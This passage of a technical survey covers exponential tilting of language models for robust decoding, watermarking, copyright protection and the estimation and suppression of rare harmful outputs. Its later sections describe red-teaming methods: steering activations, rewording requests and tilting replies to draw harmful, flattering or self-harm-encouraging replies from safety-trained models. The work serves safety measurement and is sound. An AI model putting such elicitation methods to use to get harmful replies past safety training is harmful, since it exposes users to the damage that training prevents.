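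### An opponent who chooses the weights

Sometimes the individual scores are sound and the doubt is about how to combine them, for example how much weight to give safety against helpfulness. Son, Bankes and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Multi-Objective Controlled Decoding of Large Language Models*, let an opponent choose. With scores v₁ to v_G and weights w₁ to w_G that are non-negative and add up to one, the model seeks

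max over q of min over w of { η Σ w_g × (average of v_g under q) - KL(q||p) }.

The expression is linear in w and concave in q, so the minimax theorem allows us to swap the maximum and the minimum. For fixed weights, the Donsker-Varadhan formula then solves the inner problem. The best q is the tilt of p by the weighted score, and its value is the log-partition function. What remains is

min over w of log( average under p of exp(η Σ w_g v_g) ).

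This is a convex problem with one variable per objective instead of one per possible reply. The derivative with respect to w_g is η times the average of v_g under the tilt. At the minimum, all objectives with positive weight therefore have the same average, and any objective with zero weight has an average at least as high.

Let the proxy scores 0, 1 and 3 now measure helpfulness, and let safety be 1 for the ordinary and odd answers and 0 for the rare one. At strength 2:

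| Weight on helpfulness | Log-partition function | Average helpfulness | Average safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.198 | 0.383 | 0.939 |
| 0.675 | 1.086 | 0.806 | 0.806 |
| 1 | 1.723 | 2.280 | 0.280 |

Equal weights neglect helpfulness and a weight of 1 neglects safety, while the opponent's choice of 0.675 makes the two averages equal. Equalising them is only sensible if a point of helpfulness is worth as much as a point of safety. For this reason, Son and colleagues put the scores on a common scale in one experiment, but any common scale depends on a judgement about the relative importance of helpfulness and safety.

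Their sampler, RMOD, applies the idea to 16 tokens at a time. It draws 16 candidate continuations, estimates each one's final score on every objective, and finds the worst-case weights for the objectives. It then keeps the candidate with the highest weighted value instead of sampling from the tilted distribution. RMOD took about 4.5% longer than the same procedure with fixed weights.

Son and colleagues tested RMOD with the two-billion-parameter Gemma 2 on prompts about helpfulness and harmlessness. A reply won if the lower of its two scores beat the lower score of the original model's reply. With GPT-4o as judge, RMOD won 59.1% of the time and equal weights won 57.6%. Even if the judge saw all 1,024 test prompts, each figure would have a standard error of about 1.5 points, so this is weak evidence that the opponent's weights do better than equal ones. RMOD's advantage was clearer when replies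 were scored by the reward models used to train the sampler's value estimates. It persisted with up to ten objectives, although both methods' worst-case scores fell as objectives were added.

A developer could instead assign probabilities to the possible rewards. If q cannot depend on which reward is correct, its average reward depends only on the mean reward, so tilting by the mean maximises average reward minus the KL penalty. Other aims lead to different answers. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) extends the Bayesian view of fine-tuning and replaces an uncertain reward with β log(average of exp(reward/β)), which is never below the mean and so favours uncertain outputs. *Steered Not Stirred* (2026) combines surrogate rewards to bring their tilt as close as possible to the tilt by the true reward. For small η, the best choice is the expected true reward given the surrogates,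 plus η/2 times the true reward's remaining variance. Adding a bonus for uncertainty makes sense for imitating an ideal model, but a developer worried about overrated outputs would want to subtract a penalty for it instead.

### What each method has to know

| Method | What it needs to know | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Budget based on data (Aouad and colleagues) | How many comparisons bear on a prompt | True scores are not independent and normal |
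| Hedged strength (Khalaf and colleagues) | True scores across the proxy's whole range | The sample misses the top, or there are several peaks |
| Envelope sampling (Dandapanthula and colleagues) | Limits on the judge's error, and correct labels | The limits are too tight, or too loose for a useful guarantee |
| Robust weights (Son and colleagues) | Scores that are each correct and on one scale | All the scores overrate the same output |

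One objection is that each of these defences against a misjudged score relies on an assumption about that score, as do chi-squared limits and the tempered tilt. The experiments do little to answer this objection, because in most of them the "true" score came from another model. Khalaf and colleagues suggest calibrating with a stronger reward model or an AI judge, which can have errors of its own.

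The assumption about covariance is easier to check, because a developer can label a sample from the tilted model and estimate the covariance there. Nobody can confirm limits on a judge's error over every possible reply. In the three-output example at strength 2, nearly three quarters of such a sample would be the worthless rare answer, so a few labels would expose the problem. This is a reason to tilt in small steps and collect new labels after each one, despite the cost. The check still depends on labellers recognising bad outputs, which is least certain for the tasks where developers most need a proxy.

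## Staying close to a safer model: watermarks and copyright protection, 2023 to 2026

A model's owner can choose a tilting score for purposes other than improving output quality, such as making the model's text recognisable later or making the model less likely to reproduce copyrighted books. The owner invents the watermarking score, so it cannot be wrong in the way a learned reward can. The copyright score compares two models, and only experiments can show how well it identifies copying.

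### Watermarks

A text watermark is a statistical pattern that readers do not notice but a detector with a secret key can find. Kirchenbauer and colleagues introduced the red-green watermark in 2023. Before each token is generated, software uses the key and the last few tokens to split the vocabulary pseudorandomly into green and red parts, for example two equal halves. It adds a constant δ to the logits of the green tokens and then draws the next token as usual. The detector rebuilds the splits and counts the green tokens. With equal halves, they should make up about half of a text written without the key.

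This is a tilt of strength δ whose score is 1 for green tokens and 0 for red ones. If the green tokens have total probability G under the original model, the tilt raises it to

G exp(δ) / (1 - G + G exp(δ)).

With G = 0.5 and δ = 2, the green share rises to 0.881, at a KL divergence of 0.328 nats per token. No next-token distribution within 0.328 nats of the original has a higher green share.

The same number determines how easy the watermark is to detect. In unmarked text, each token is green with probability one half. The chance that at least 88.1% of n unmarked tokens are green is at most exp(-0.328n), by the argument behind Cramér's theorem. The constant is 0.328 because that is also the KL divergence of a coin that lands heads with probability 0.881 from a fair coin. The table gives the number of tokens at which this bound reaches one in a million.

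| δ | Green share | KL divergence per token (nats) | Tokens needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.622 | 0.030 | 456 |
| 1 | 0.731 | 0.111 | 125 |
| 2 | 0.881 | 0.328 | 43 |
| 4 | 0.982 | 0.603 | 23 |

A watermarked text of this length reaches the threshold only about half the time, so a detector needs longer texts to rarely miss a watermark. For small δ the divergence is about δ²/8, so halving δ quadruples the length needed.

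All this assumes that half the probability is green at every position. If the model instead gives one token a probability of 0.99 and all the others have the opposite colour, δ = 2 gives a green share of only 0.534, averaged over the two possible colourings. Text that is highly predictable to the model is therefore hard to watermark.

Later researchers derived the watermark from the trade-off. *Towards Better Statistical Understanding of Watermarking LLMs* (2024) minimises the KL divergence needed for a given rise in green probability. *Watermarking Diffusion Language Models* (2025) fixes the KL budget for each token and solves for the δ that uses it up, so δ varies from token to token.

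*A Unified Framework for LLM Watermarks* (Gloaguen, Staab and colleagues, 2026) shows that many existing schemes maximise the detector's average score under different constraints. A KL penalty gives the red-green watermark, which is an exponential tilt, and a chi-squared limit gives one layer of SynthID, Google's watermark. The researchers tested the schemes on 200-token answers from an eight-billion-parameter Llama model, at a 1% false-alarm rate. For a given KL divergence, the red-green watermark was the easiest to detect, as the theory predicts. But when they measured quality by how improbable the text was under another language model, a scheme designed for that measure did better, so the tilt is the best watermark only if KL divergence is the right measure of damage.

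Some watermarks cause no distortion on average. In Scott Aaronson's 2023 scheme, the key assigns each token a random number, and the model picks the token with the highest sum of that number and its log-probability. Averaged over keys, this reproduces the original distribution exactly. But with any one key the choice is deterministic, so the same prompt always gets the same answer. Gloaguen and colleagues found that schemes of this kind kept quality high but made repeated answers much more alike. *HeavyWater and SimplexWater* (2025) also starts from distortion-free watermarks, then lets owners add a tilt toward high-scoring tokens, which makes detection easier but introduces some distortion.

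### The geometric mixture of two models

Language models can memorise passages from their training data and recite them. One remedy is to pair a capable but risky model r with a safe model s, usually a weaker one, that never saw the copyrighted text. We then look for the distribution q that is closest to r among those within k nats of s:

minimise KL(q||r) subject to KL(q||s) ≤ k.

If r is already within the budget, the answer is r. Otherwise we attach a multiplier λ to the limit and set γ = λ/(1 + λ). Writing out the logarithms gives

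KL(q||r) + λ KL(q||s) = (1 + λ) × ( KL(q||mixture) - log Z ),

where the mixture is r^(1-γ) s^γ / Z and Z makes its probabilities add up to one. The right side is smallest when q is the mixture. Now choose λ so that the mixture uses the budget exactly. Any other q within the budget has a KL(q||s) no larger than the mixture's, so its KL(q||r) must be larger. The solution is therefore a geometric mixture of the two models.

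Since r^(1-γ) s^γ equals r × exp(-γ log(r/s)), the mixture is also the risky model tilted with strength -γ, using log(r/s) as the score. This score is high for outputs that the risky model finds far more likely than the safe one does, as happens with memorised text. (Machine-learning researchers call such a mixture a product of experts, and one defence against model copying is built on it.)

Suppose a prompt quotes the opening of a famous novel. The risky model puts almost all its probability on the novel's next word. The safe model does not predict that word, and it gives good and clumsy alternatives similar probabilities.

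| γ | Memorised word | Good alternative | Clumsy alternative | KL divergence from safe model (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (risky model) | 0.980 | 0.018 | 0.002 | 4.423 |
| 0.25 | 0.864 | 0.114 | 0.022 | 3.615 |
| 0.5 | 0.440 | 0.420 | 0.140 | 1.420 |
| 0.75 | 0.084 | 0.580 | 0.335 | 0.142 |
| 1 (safe model) | 0.010 | 0.495 | 0.495 | 0 |

At γ = 0.75, the memorised word is already unlikely, but the mixture still gives the good alternative a higher probability than the clumsy one, entirely because of the risky model.

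### Near-access-freeness

In *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models* (2023), Vyas, Kakade and Barak introduced the idea of limiting a model's divergence from a safe model. To prove infringement in the United States, a copyright holder must show that the defendant had access to the work and that the result is substantially similar to it. Vyas and colleagues formalised access by comparing the model with safe models, each trained without a particular copyrighted work. A model is k-near-access-free if, for every prompt and every such work, its output distribution diverges from that of the corresponding safe model by at most k.

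Training a separate safe model for every work would be impractical, so the method splits the training data in two and trains one model on each half. If each work appears in only one half, the model trained on the other half is safe for it. The method then combines the two models, q₁ and q₂, into the geometric mixture with γ = 0.5, which is √(q₁q₂)/Z, where Z is the normalizing constant. The mixture's KL divergences from the two models add up to 2 log(1/Z), and since neither can be negative, neither can exceed that sum.

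Suppose two models each recite a different memorised work half the time and otherwise behave identically. The mixture never recites either work, because each work has zero probability under one of the models. Its divergence from each model is log 2, or 0.693 nats.

This depends on keeping every copy of a work, and every long quotation from it, in the same half, which is probably impossible for a popular book on the open web.

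### Anchored Decoding

*Anchored Decoding* (He, Hayase and colleagues, 2026) avoids the split by using a single safe model trained only on public-domain and openly licensed text. Its main pair of models is the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 and TinyComma, a 1.8-billion-parameter safe model that the researchers trained themselves to share Llama's vocabulary.

Finding the best mixture over whole replies is infeasible, so the method solves the problem at each token, with an allowance that depends on what has gone before. The user picks a rate of k nats per token, which makes the total budget K = 200k for a 200-token reply. The allowance for token number t is

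kt - (divergence used so far) - (prefix debt),

or zero if this is negative. The prefix debt measures how familiar the prompt looks to the risky model. It is the average of the five largest positive values of log(r/s) among the prompt's tokens.

With k = 1 and a debt of 6 nats, for example, the first six tokens come from the safe model alone. If the next ten tokens use 0.1 nats each, the seventeenth has an allowance of 17 - 1 - 6 = 10 nats. The method can thus save budget where the models agree and use it later where they differ sharply.

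The per-token divergences add up over a reply, and the running account keeps their sum at or below K for every reply, so KL(q||s) is at most K.

He and colleagues prompted the models with passages from 16 copyrighted novels and compared the continuations with the originals on six measures of overlap. GPT-4.1 mini graded fluency from 1 to 5. To test factual accuracy, they had the models write short biographies and measured the percentage of claims that web searches supported. In the fourth column of the table, 0% is the risky model's level of copying and 100% is the safe model's.

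| k (nats per token) | Total budget K | Longest copied run (words) | Reduction in copying | Fluency | Claims supported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe model alone | 0 | 1.7 | 100% | 3.02 | 9.4% |
| 0.5 | 100 | 1.7 | 100% | 3.52 | 24.1% |
| 1 | 200 | 1.7 | 100% | 3.77 | 42.6% |
| 2 | 400 | 1.9 | 98% | 3.93 | 51.6% |
| 5 | 1,000 | 3.5 | 80% | 4.02 | 53.3% |
| 10 | 2,000 | 5.8 | 55% | 4.02 | 53.5% |
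| 15 | 3,000 | 9.9 | 10% | 4.02 | 53.6% |
| Risky model alone | no limit | 10.7 | 0% | 4.04 | 52.0% |

The paper highlights k = 5, the most fluent and accurate setting that removes at least 75% of the copying. I find k = 2 more impressive because it removes nearly all the measured copying, leaves accuracy unchanged and lowers fluency by only 0.1.

Smaller budgets reduce accuracy because the safe model has learned so few facts. At k = 0.5, a generated biography of the South Korean singer IU gave her birthplace as Los Angeles, while at k = 1 it correctly gave South Korea. Accuracy falls most on facts about obscure people, since a large log(r/s) can equally reflect a fact that only the risky model has learned.

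TokenSwap was the best of the other methods that removed at least 75% of the copying. It takes the probabilities of common words like "the" from the small model, and it reached a fluency of 3.77 and an accuracy of 44%. CP-Fuse, another near-access-free method, did much worse, but it was designed for two equally capable models trained on separate data.

Anchored Decoding took about 1.1 times as long as Llama alone to generate text. A second version works byte by byte, so the two models need not share a vocabulary. It took 1.5 times as long, and computing the prefix debt delayed the first byte by more than three seconds.

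### The chance of one verbatim passage

A KL budget limits an average over replies, which is a weak limit on any single reply. Take a passage of 200 tokens, and suppose the safe model's log-probabilities average -3 per token, so that it would produce the passage with probability b = exp(-600). If q produces it with probability a, then

a log(a/b) + (1 - a) log((1 - a)/(1 - b)) ≤ KL(q||s),

because sorting replies into "this passage" and "anything else" cannot increase the divergence. A budget of 200 nats for the whole reply therefore allows a to be as high as 33%. To keep a below one in a thousand, the budget would have to be under 0.6 nats for all 200 tokens together.

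A limit on the largest likelihood ratio is far stronger than a KL limit. If q(y) never exceeds exp(K) s(y), then K = 200 keeps the passage's probability below exp(-400). Vyas and colleagues use both measures, and prove that a KL limit gives a similar bound only if log(q/s) is rarely far from its average. In tests by He and colleagues, a version of their method that limits the ratio gave a better trade-off between copying and fluency, but a worse one between copying and factual accuracy.

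The standard version does have one advantage over a bare KL limit, because its running account applies to every reply and not just on average. With k = 1 and the passage's improbability spread evenly, the memorised tokens can have an average probability of at most about 0.56, so the whole passage has a probability of at most about 10^-51. Saving up the allowance weakens this protection. If the two models agreed on the first 150 tokens and there were no prefix debt, all 200 nats would be available for the last 50 tokens, and a memorised passage of that length would need only 150 nats.

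At the highlighted setting of k = 5, the guarantee does not rule out the 200-token passage, since the allowance of 1,000 nats exceeds the 600 needed to produce it every time. He et al. report that the constraint rarely binds even at k = 3. The measured protection probably comes mostly from the first few tokens, where the allowance is small and most copying begins. For instance, the method wrote a new continuation of a passage from Donna Tartt's *The Goldfinch* at k = 10 but began reciting the novel at k = 15.

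Cohen (2025), in *Blameless Users in a Clean Room*, proves that a near-access-free model can still reveal its entire training set to a user who prompts it repeatedly. He constructs a model whose replies are almost random bits, slightly biased toward the bits of the training data, so the user can recover the data by combining enough replies. This model is contrived, and Cohen accepts that near-access-freeness may be useful in practice. But Anchored Decoding also starts a new budget with each reply, so its guarantee does not cover a user who requests a novel in 200-token pieces.

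### Closeness to a safe model and the legal test

Courts ask whether the output is substantially similar to the plaintiff's work, and a small divergence from a safe model is not enough to settle that. Vyas and colleagues thought their guarantee was stronger than showing a lack of similarity, but left open whether courts would accept it. The legal scholars Lee, Cooper and Grimmelmann, whom Cohen cites for the sharpest criticism, reject it because someone who copied a work cannot escape liability by showing that they would otherwise have copied it from somewhere else.

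This could easily happen, because openly licensed blogs and forums quote famous books. The safe model may have memorised some of the same lines, and staying close to it would then preserve the copying. The obscure facts show that the test also errs in the other direction, since copyright does not protect facts. He and colleagues acknowledge both problems and warn against drawing legal conclusions from their work.

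Cohen proposes a different guarantee, which protects users instead of certifying outputs. A user who would be very unlikely to copy a work using a model trained without that work should also be unlikely to copy it using the real model, whatever prompts they choose and however many. He proves that differentially private training, which limits the influence of each training item on the model, provides this guarantee if each copyrighted work contributes to at most one item. His bound on the risk grows in proportion to the number of copyrighted works in the training data, so he regards the result as mostly theoretical.

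## Tilting toward failures to measure them and train them away, 2024 to 2026

A developer who tests a language model on a few thousand replies will probably miss a failure that occurs once in a million. Users of a popular model may still meet it every day, because they send far more requests than developers test. Evaluators therefore tilt the model toward failures to make them common. They can then estimate how often the original model fails, or train the model on the failures they find.

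In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) measured how much ordinary tests miss. They sent 313 openly harmful requests to five safety-trained models, without trying to bypass that training, and an automated judge marked each reply as harmful or not. The table gives the share of requests that produced at least one harmful reply.

| Model | One reply, most likely token at each step | 10,000 random replies |
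|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Some of the increase could come from the judge's mistakes. A judge that wrongly flags one harmless reply in 10,000 will flag at least one of 10,000 harmless replies 63% of the time. But Olmo's 17.9% suggests a false-alarm rate of at most about 2 in 100,000, which is too low to explain the Llama and Qwen figures.

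### Working back from a tilted sample

Let P be the probability of failure under the original model p. If failures score 1 and all other replies score 0, a tilt of strength η multiplies the odds of failure by exp(η). For P = 10^-6, a tilt of strength log(10^6), or 13.8, makes about half of the samples failures. The tilted distribution then has a KL divergence of 6.2 nats from p.

Importance sampling recovers P from draws that come from another distribution q. Summing over failures only,

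P = Σ p(y) = Σ q(y) × p(y)/q(y).

P is therefore the average score of draws from q, where a failure scores p(y)/q(y) and any other reply scores zero. The formula holds for every q that can produce all the failures p can. In the example, the tilt makes each failure 500,000 times as likely, so each one scores 1/500,000, or 2 × 10^-6. If 50 of 100 draws are failures, the estimate is 0.5 × 2 × 10^-6 = 10^-6, the original probability.

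The number of failures in 100 such draws typically varies by about 5, so the estimate has an error of about 10%. Getting the same accuracy by counting failures among ordinary replies would take about 100 million draws.

Drawing from the tilt is hard because rejection sampling would use about 500,000 ordinary replies for each tilted one, which removes the saving. The exact weights also depend on the normalising constant, which contains the unknown P, but we can avoid this by dividing the odds of failure in the tilted sample by exp(η). In practice, evaluators draw from some other model that fails often and compute p(y) and q(y) for each reply. The ideal distribution to draw from is p restricted to its failures, which the tilt approaches as η grows. With that distribution, every weight equals P, so a single draw gives the exact answer.

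### When the weights make the estimate useless

Suppose half the failures are blunt and half are subtle, so each kind has probability 5 × 10^-7 under p. The model q gives a blunt failure half the time but a subtle one only once in a million draws. A sample of 1,000 draws will usually contain about 500 blunt failures, each with weight 10^-6, and no subtle ones. The estimate is then 5 × 10^-7, half the true rate. About one sample in a thousand contains a subtle failure, whose weight of 0.5 raises the estimate to about 5 × 10^-4, 500 times the true rate.

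Nearly every individual estimate is wrong, even though the estimates average to the right value over many samples. A typical sample shows no sign of the error, because it contains plenty of failures, all with the same weight.

Xun, Johnson and colleagues (2026), in *PosteriorBench*, give the variance of the estimate as a fraction of P²:

(R/q(S) - 1)/n,

where n is the number of draws and q(S) is the probability that q fails. To get R, take the share of all failures that a given failure makes up under p, divide it by the same share under q, and average this ratio over p's failures. Here R is about 125,000 and q(S) is 0.5, so an error of 10% takes 25 million draws. That is only four times better than ordinary sampling.

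Xun and colleagues also cite a simpler rule. Under mild conditions, an accurate estimate needs about exp(KL(p_S||q_S))/q(S) draws, where p_S and q_S are the two models restricted to their failures. With fewer draws, the estimate will probably be too low. In the example, the rule gives only about 700 draws, far too few. The rule works when log(p/q) is usually close to its average over p's failures, but here it takes two very different values.

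To test real samplers, Xun and colleagues first measured accurate rates for simple behaviours, such as swearing or mentioning goblins, by drawing 50 million short replies to each of 20 prompts from a Qwen model with 800 million parameters. They chose 21 tasks with rates from about one in 100,000 to one in ten, and estimated each rate from 960 draws per sampler. The best samplers built from written prompts were off by about 3 to 4.5 nats on average, a factor of 20 to 90. Of the samplers used on their own, one fine-tuned on examples of the behaviour had the lowest error, 1.4 nats, or a factor of four.

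That fine-tuning used about four million model runs, three quarters of them to collect ordinary replies. Counting the behaviour in those three million replies would measure a rate of one in 100,000 to within about 20%, so the fine-tuned sampler was a much worse way to measure a single rate than counting in the data used to build it. Importance sampling did work when q was close enough. The samplers that needed fewer than 960 draws by the simpler rule had a median error of 7%, while the others mostly gave estimates that were too low.

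### Steering a model toward harmful replies

Angell and colleagues build q by adding a fixed vector to the model's internal activations, which makes harmful replies more common. This q is not an exponential tilt of p and can be far from it. To keep it closer, they mix in a share m of the original model's probabilities at each token and switch to the original model after t tokens to finish the reply.

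These adjustments also limit the weights. The mixture gives every token at least m times its original probability, so no weight can exceed (1/m)^t. With m = 0.5, this limit is 1,024 when t = 10, but about 10^30 when t = 100, which is too large to offer any protection.

They use a tenth of the requests to choose the steering strength, m and t, estimating which combination brings q closest in KL divergence to p restricted to its failures. They then draw 1,000 replies to each request. The estimates generally agreed with those from 10,000 ordinary replies, and the method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples overall. It also matched or beat ordinary sampling in tests of flattery and invented facts, which used two models and 20 questions for each behaviour. The advantage was largest where failures were rarest.

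A factor of 10 to 20 is useful, but far smaller than the ideal tilt's million-fold saving. The comparison also provides little evidence about failure rates well below one in 10,000, because 10,000 ordinary replies would usually contain no failures at those rates.

This affects the paper's most striking result. Grok-3 reworded 309 of the requests in 25 ways each, without trying to defeat the models' safety training. For one request, the estimated rate of harmful replies from Llama-3.1-8B rose from about one in eight million to 28%. Ordinary sampling confirmed that the most dangerous rewordings quickly produce harmful replies. The low estimates, some near 10^-12, have no such check, and too few draws tend to make an estimate too low, so the true change may be smaller than estimated.

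Angell and colleagues also use the estimates to forecast risk. If F(τ) is the fraction of requests with a failure rate of at most τ, the chance that at least one of n new requests has a failure rate above τ is 1 - F(τ)^n. They estimated F from a random 30% of the 7,725 reworded requests, and the estimate predicted the other 70% well. But because the split was random, nearly every request in the 70% had another version of the same request in the 30%, which made the test easier than forecasting for new users.

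Steering worked less reliably in Xun and colleagues' tests. It reached a 10% failure rate in every run on only 12 of the 21 tasks. Success depended more on the type of behaviour than on how rare it was. Steering could produce swearing or Chinese characters but not mentions of goblins. Mixing in the original model brought every type of sampler they tried it on closer to the true distribution of failures.

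### Reaching a rare failure in steps

With a graded score, we can estimate the probability of a rare event by working through less rare ones. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) describes multilevel splitting, which expresses the probability of a very high score as the probability of passing a low threshold, times the probability of passing a higher one given the first, and so on.

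A one-in-a-million event can be split into six steps, each with probability 0.1. With n independent draws per step, the product of the six estimated probabilities has a relative variance of about 6 × 9/n. A relative error of 10% therefore requires 5,400 draws per step, or a total of 32,400, compared with 100 million for ordinary sampling. In practice the draws are not fully independent, because each step starts from copies of the texts that passed the previous step.

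Adaptive Multilevel Twisted SMC, which Liu and colleagues published in August 2026, applies the idea to language models. It builds on the method of Zhao and colleagues, in which a learned lookahead guides a set of partial texts. A lookahead for rare failures is hard to train from yes-or-no labels, because the early samples may contain no failures. According to Xun and colleagues, the multilevel version trains the lookahead toward samples with higher and higher classifier scores.

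Xun and colleagues left the method out of their benchmark because it needs a graded score and they provide only yes-or-no labels. They argue that most real failures, such as an agent trying to hack a website, have no intermediate stage. To use the method on such failures, someone has to design a score for each behaviour, and a poor score can lead the search away from the failures. For instance, replies that sound more alarming are not always closer to being dangerous.

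*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) also works through increasingly severe events, but without access to the model's internals. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (2026) compares several methods on a prompt with a failure rate of about 9 in 100,000. Twisted SMC's estimates were off by 70% on average, and it found no failures in 7.5% of runs. Weighted ensemble sampling uses the model's internal representations to track progress, and the estimates from several versions of it were off by 11% to 45%. One prompt is not enough to rank the methods in general.

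Tilts of different strengths can replace thresholds. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) samples exponential tilts in both directions and combines them to reconstruct the original distribution of the score. Strong tilts sample the tail, and weaker ones connect those samples to ordinary outputs. The study used a small model that writes children's stories, and the rare events were stories with unusually difficult text, so it tests the method rather than safety.

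### Extrapolating from a less safe model

Developers often have a less safe version of the same model, in which the failures are common. Logit Path Extrapolation, which Francisco Pernice and Santiago Aranguri introduced in 2026, combines the two models' next-token probabilities in a geometric mixture, with power 1-γ on the less safe model and γ on the original, so that γ = 1 gives the original model. The method measures the failure rate at several smaller values of γ. Where the rate is below one half, its logarithm falls roughly linearly as γ rises, so a line fitted to these measurements and extended to γ = 1 estimates the original model's failure rate.

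Pernice and Aranguri tested the method on Qwen 3 4B and a version with its tendency to refuse removed. They took harmful requests that the original model never complied with in 100 attempts, and tested whether the method could identify those the original model complied with at least once in 100,000 attempts. The method did this as well as ordinary sampling while using up to 30 times fewer replies, and better than importance sampling. The test measures how well the method ranks requests by risk, which it can do even when its estimated rates are wrong.

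The straight line is an empirical finding. To see when it should hold, suppose we mix the probabilities of whole replies instead of single tokens. The mixture is then a tilt of the original model with strength 1-γ, and its score is

w = log(less safe probability / original probability).

The slope of the log failure rate against the strength is the average of w among failures minus its average among all replies. This slope changes at a rate equal to the variance of w among failures minus its variance among all replies. The line is therefore straight only where the two variances are equal, and they may not be.

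Small samples add another error. Suppose 10 of 100 replies fail at γ = 0.4 and 1 of 100 at γ = 0.6. Extending the line to γ = 1 then gives a failure rate of 1 in 10,000. If 2 replies had failed by chance at γ = 0.6 instead of 1, the predicted rate would be eight times higher.

*Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) needs only one batch of labelled replies to estimate both the failure rate and its slope as the mixture changes. It calculates the slope by using the replies' token probabilities to find how each reply's probability changes with the mixture. It still assumes that the slope stays constant all the way to the original model.

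Extrapolation and importance sampling can both miss failures that the less safe model rarely produces. In the earlier example, mixing in a model that gives only blunt failures would reveal almost nothing about the subtle ones. Importance sampling converges to the right answer with enough draws, whereas extra draws cannot correct an extrapolation if the true curve bends. But extrapolation avoids the very large weights that can ruin an importance-sampling estimate. A developer who has both models could run both methods and treat any disagreement as a warning.

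An older approach estimates the probability of failures without searching for them. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) includes methods that extrapolate from the model's internal activations, so they can give an estimate even when no sample contains a failure.

### Finding examples for an audit

An auditor may want examples of a failure more than an estimate of its rate, since a developer can study the examples and use them as training data. *BLOOM-WILT* (Skapars and Manino, 2026) extends BLOOM, a pipeline in which one language model plays the user and then judges the conversation. The extension revises the simulated user's messages between rounds and tilts the replies of the model under test.

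For the tilt, they run that model twice at each token, once normally and once with instructions to show the behaviour. The next token then has probability proportional to

(normal probability) × (instructed probability)^η.

This is a token-level tilt of strength η whose score is the log of the instructed probability. It favours tokens that are plausible under both the normal model and one instructed to misbehave. A floor also removes any token whose probability under the normal model is too low. The method needs the model's token probabilities but not its weights.

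In their main test, Skapars and Manino checked whether Qwen3.5-4B encouraged self-harm in 100 three-turn conversations. The judge rated how strongly each conversation showed the behaviour, and the table gives the average rating as a percentage of the maximum. Computing time was about the same for all rows except the first.

| Method | Average rating |
|---|---|
| One conversation per scenario | 23.5% |
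| Best of several conversations | 51.0% |
| Revised user messages | 66.2% |
| Tilted replies | 99.5% |
| Both | 100% |

Across four models and eight behaviours, the combined method beat the BLOOM baseline in 30 of 32 settings. Nearly all of the improvement came from the tilt.

These percentages measure how severe the selected conversations are, not how often the model encourages self-harm. Skapars and Manino check that the replies are realistic by measuring the average probability that the normal model gave the chosen tokens, which was 54% with the tilt and 51% for the baseline. However, an average can hide one very unlikely token. In a 200-token reply, replacing a typical token with a one-in-a-million token lowers the average by only about a quarter of a percentage point, but it may make the whole reply hundreds of thousands of times rarer.

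Importance weighting could in principle estimate a failure rate from such samples, because the tilted probabilities are known. But the estimate would leave out every failure that includes a token below the floor, and it would require all the draws, not just the worst conversations.

### Training against the low-reward tail

Ordinary reinforcement learning has the same sampling problem as ordinary testing. It lowers the probability of a bad reply directly only when the model happens to produce that reply during training. As training succeeds, this happens less and less often. Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2025), in *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference*, address this with a method called RePULSe. It samples from the current model tilted toward low reward,

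p(y) exp(-λ × reward(y)) / Z,

and lowers the log-probability of the replies it finds, while standard reinforcement learning continues to raise the average reward.

For a fixed λ, the extra training step is exactly the gradient of the log-partition function. Differentiating log Z with respect to the model's weights gives

Σ tilt(y) × (gradient of log p(y)),

which is the average direction that raises the log-probability of tilted samples. RePULSe moves the weights the opposite way. Apart from any KL penalty, it therefore minimises

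-(average reward) + c × log(average of exp(-λ × reward)),

where c sets the importance of the second term. By the Donsker-Varadhan formula, that term is c times the highest value of -λ × (average reward) - KL(q||p) over all q. RePULSe thus trains the model against the KL-penalised adversary of robust control as well as for a high average.

In the three-output example, let the rewards be minus the harm scores, giving 0, -1 and -3. At λ = 2, the tilted model gives the rare answer 72% of the time, compared with 1% for the original model. Suppose training then removes the odd answer and reduces the rare one to one in a million. With the same λ, the tilted model gives the rare answer about once in 2,500 draws, much more often than the trained model does, but λ must still be large enough to find the failures that remain.

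A second language model, q, learns to produce these samples, and importance weights correct for the difference between q and the tilted distribution. Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues train q to minimise KL(tilt||q), which penalises q for missing any kind of bad reply.

The smallest RePULSe experiment used a single prompt and completions of at most two tokens, short enough to compute the exact total probability of completions containing a word from a list of mostly swear words. Standard methods reduced this total quickly and then stalled, while RePULSe kept reducing it and ended much lower, with nearly the same average reward.

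They then trained models of 135 million and about one billion parameters on 20,000 prompts. RePULSe uses two sets of samples per step, so they gave it half as many updates as the other methods. It still achieved a better trade-off between average performance and the frequency of very low rewards, although for the smaller model only where bad replies were already rare. Models trained with it also seemed to resist an automated attack better, but that test used only ten prompts.

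These results depended on a strong KL penalty, which let training nearly finish within the available computing time. With a weaker penalty, RePULSe did far worse than methods that had twice as many updates. It may also work less well on a model that is already quite safe, because its second model has few failures to learn from. Xun and colleagues found that contrastive twist learning, which RePULSe adapts to train its second model, did no better than fine-tuning on collected failures. But their version used only yes-or-no labels, whereas RePULSe uses a graded reward for every reply.

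The reward model's scores also determine which replies count as bad, in training and in most of the tests. RePULSe will therefore suppress good replies that the reward model scores far too low. RePULSe's second model is harmful by design, and Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues warn that a capable one could do damage if it leaked.

### Giving hard examples more weight

Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues trace the idea of penalising bad outcomes exponentially to Howard and Matheson's 1972 work on decisions under risk. Later methods trained on only the worst few per cent of outcomes, which wastes most of the samples (95 of every 100 when training on the worst 5%).

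Adversarial training for language models instead creates attacks during training and teaches the model to refuse them. In 2024, Xhonneux and colleagues reduced the computation this requires by altering the numbers that represent a prompt inside the model rather than searching for new wording. Their methods, CAT and CAPO, give every attack in a batch the same weight.

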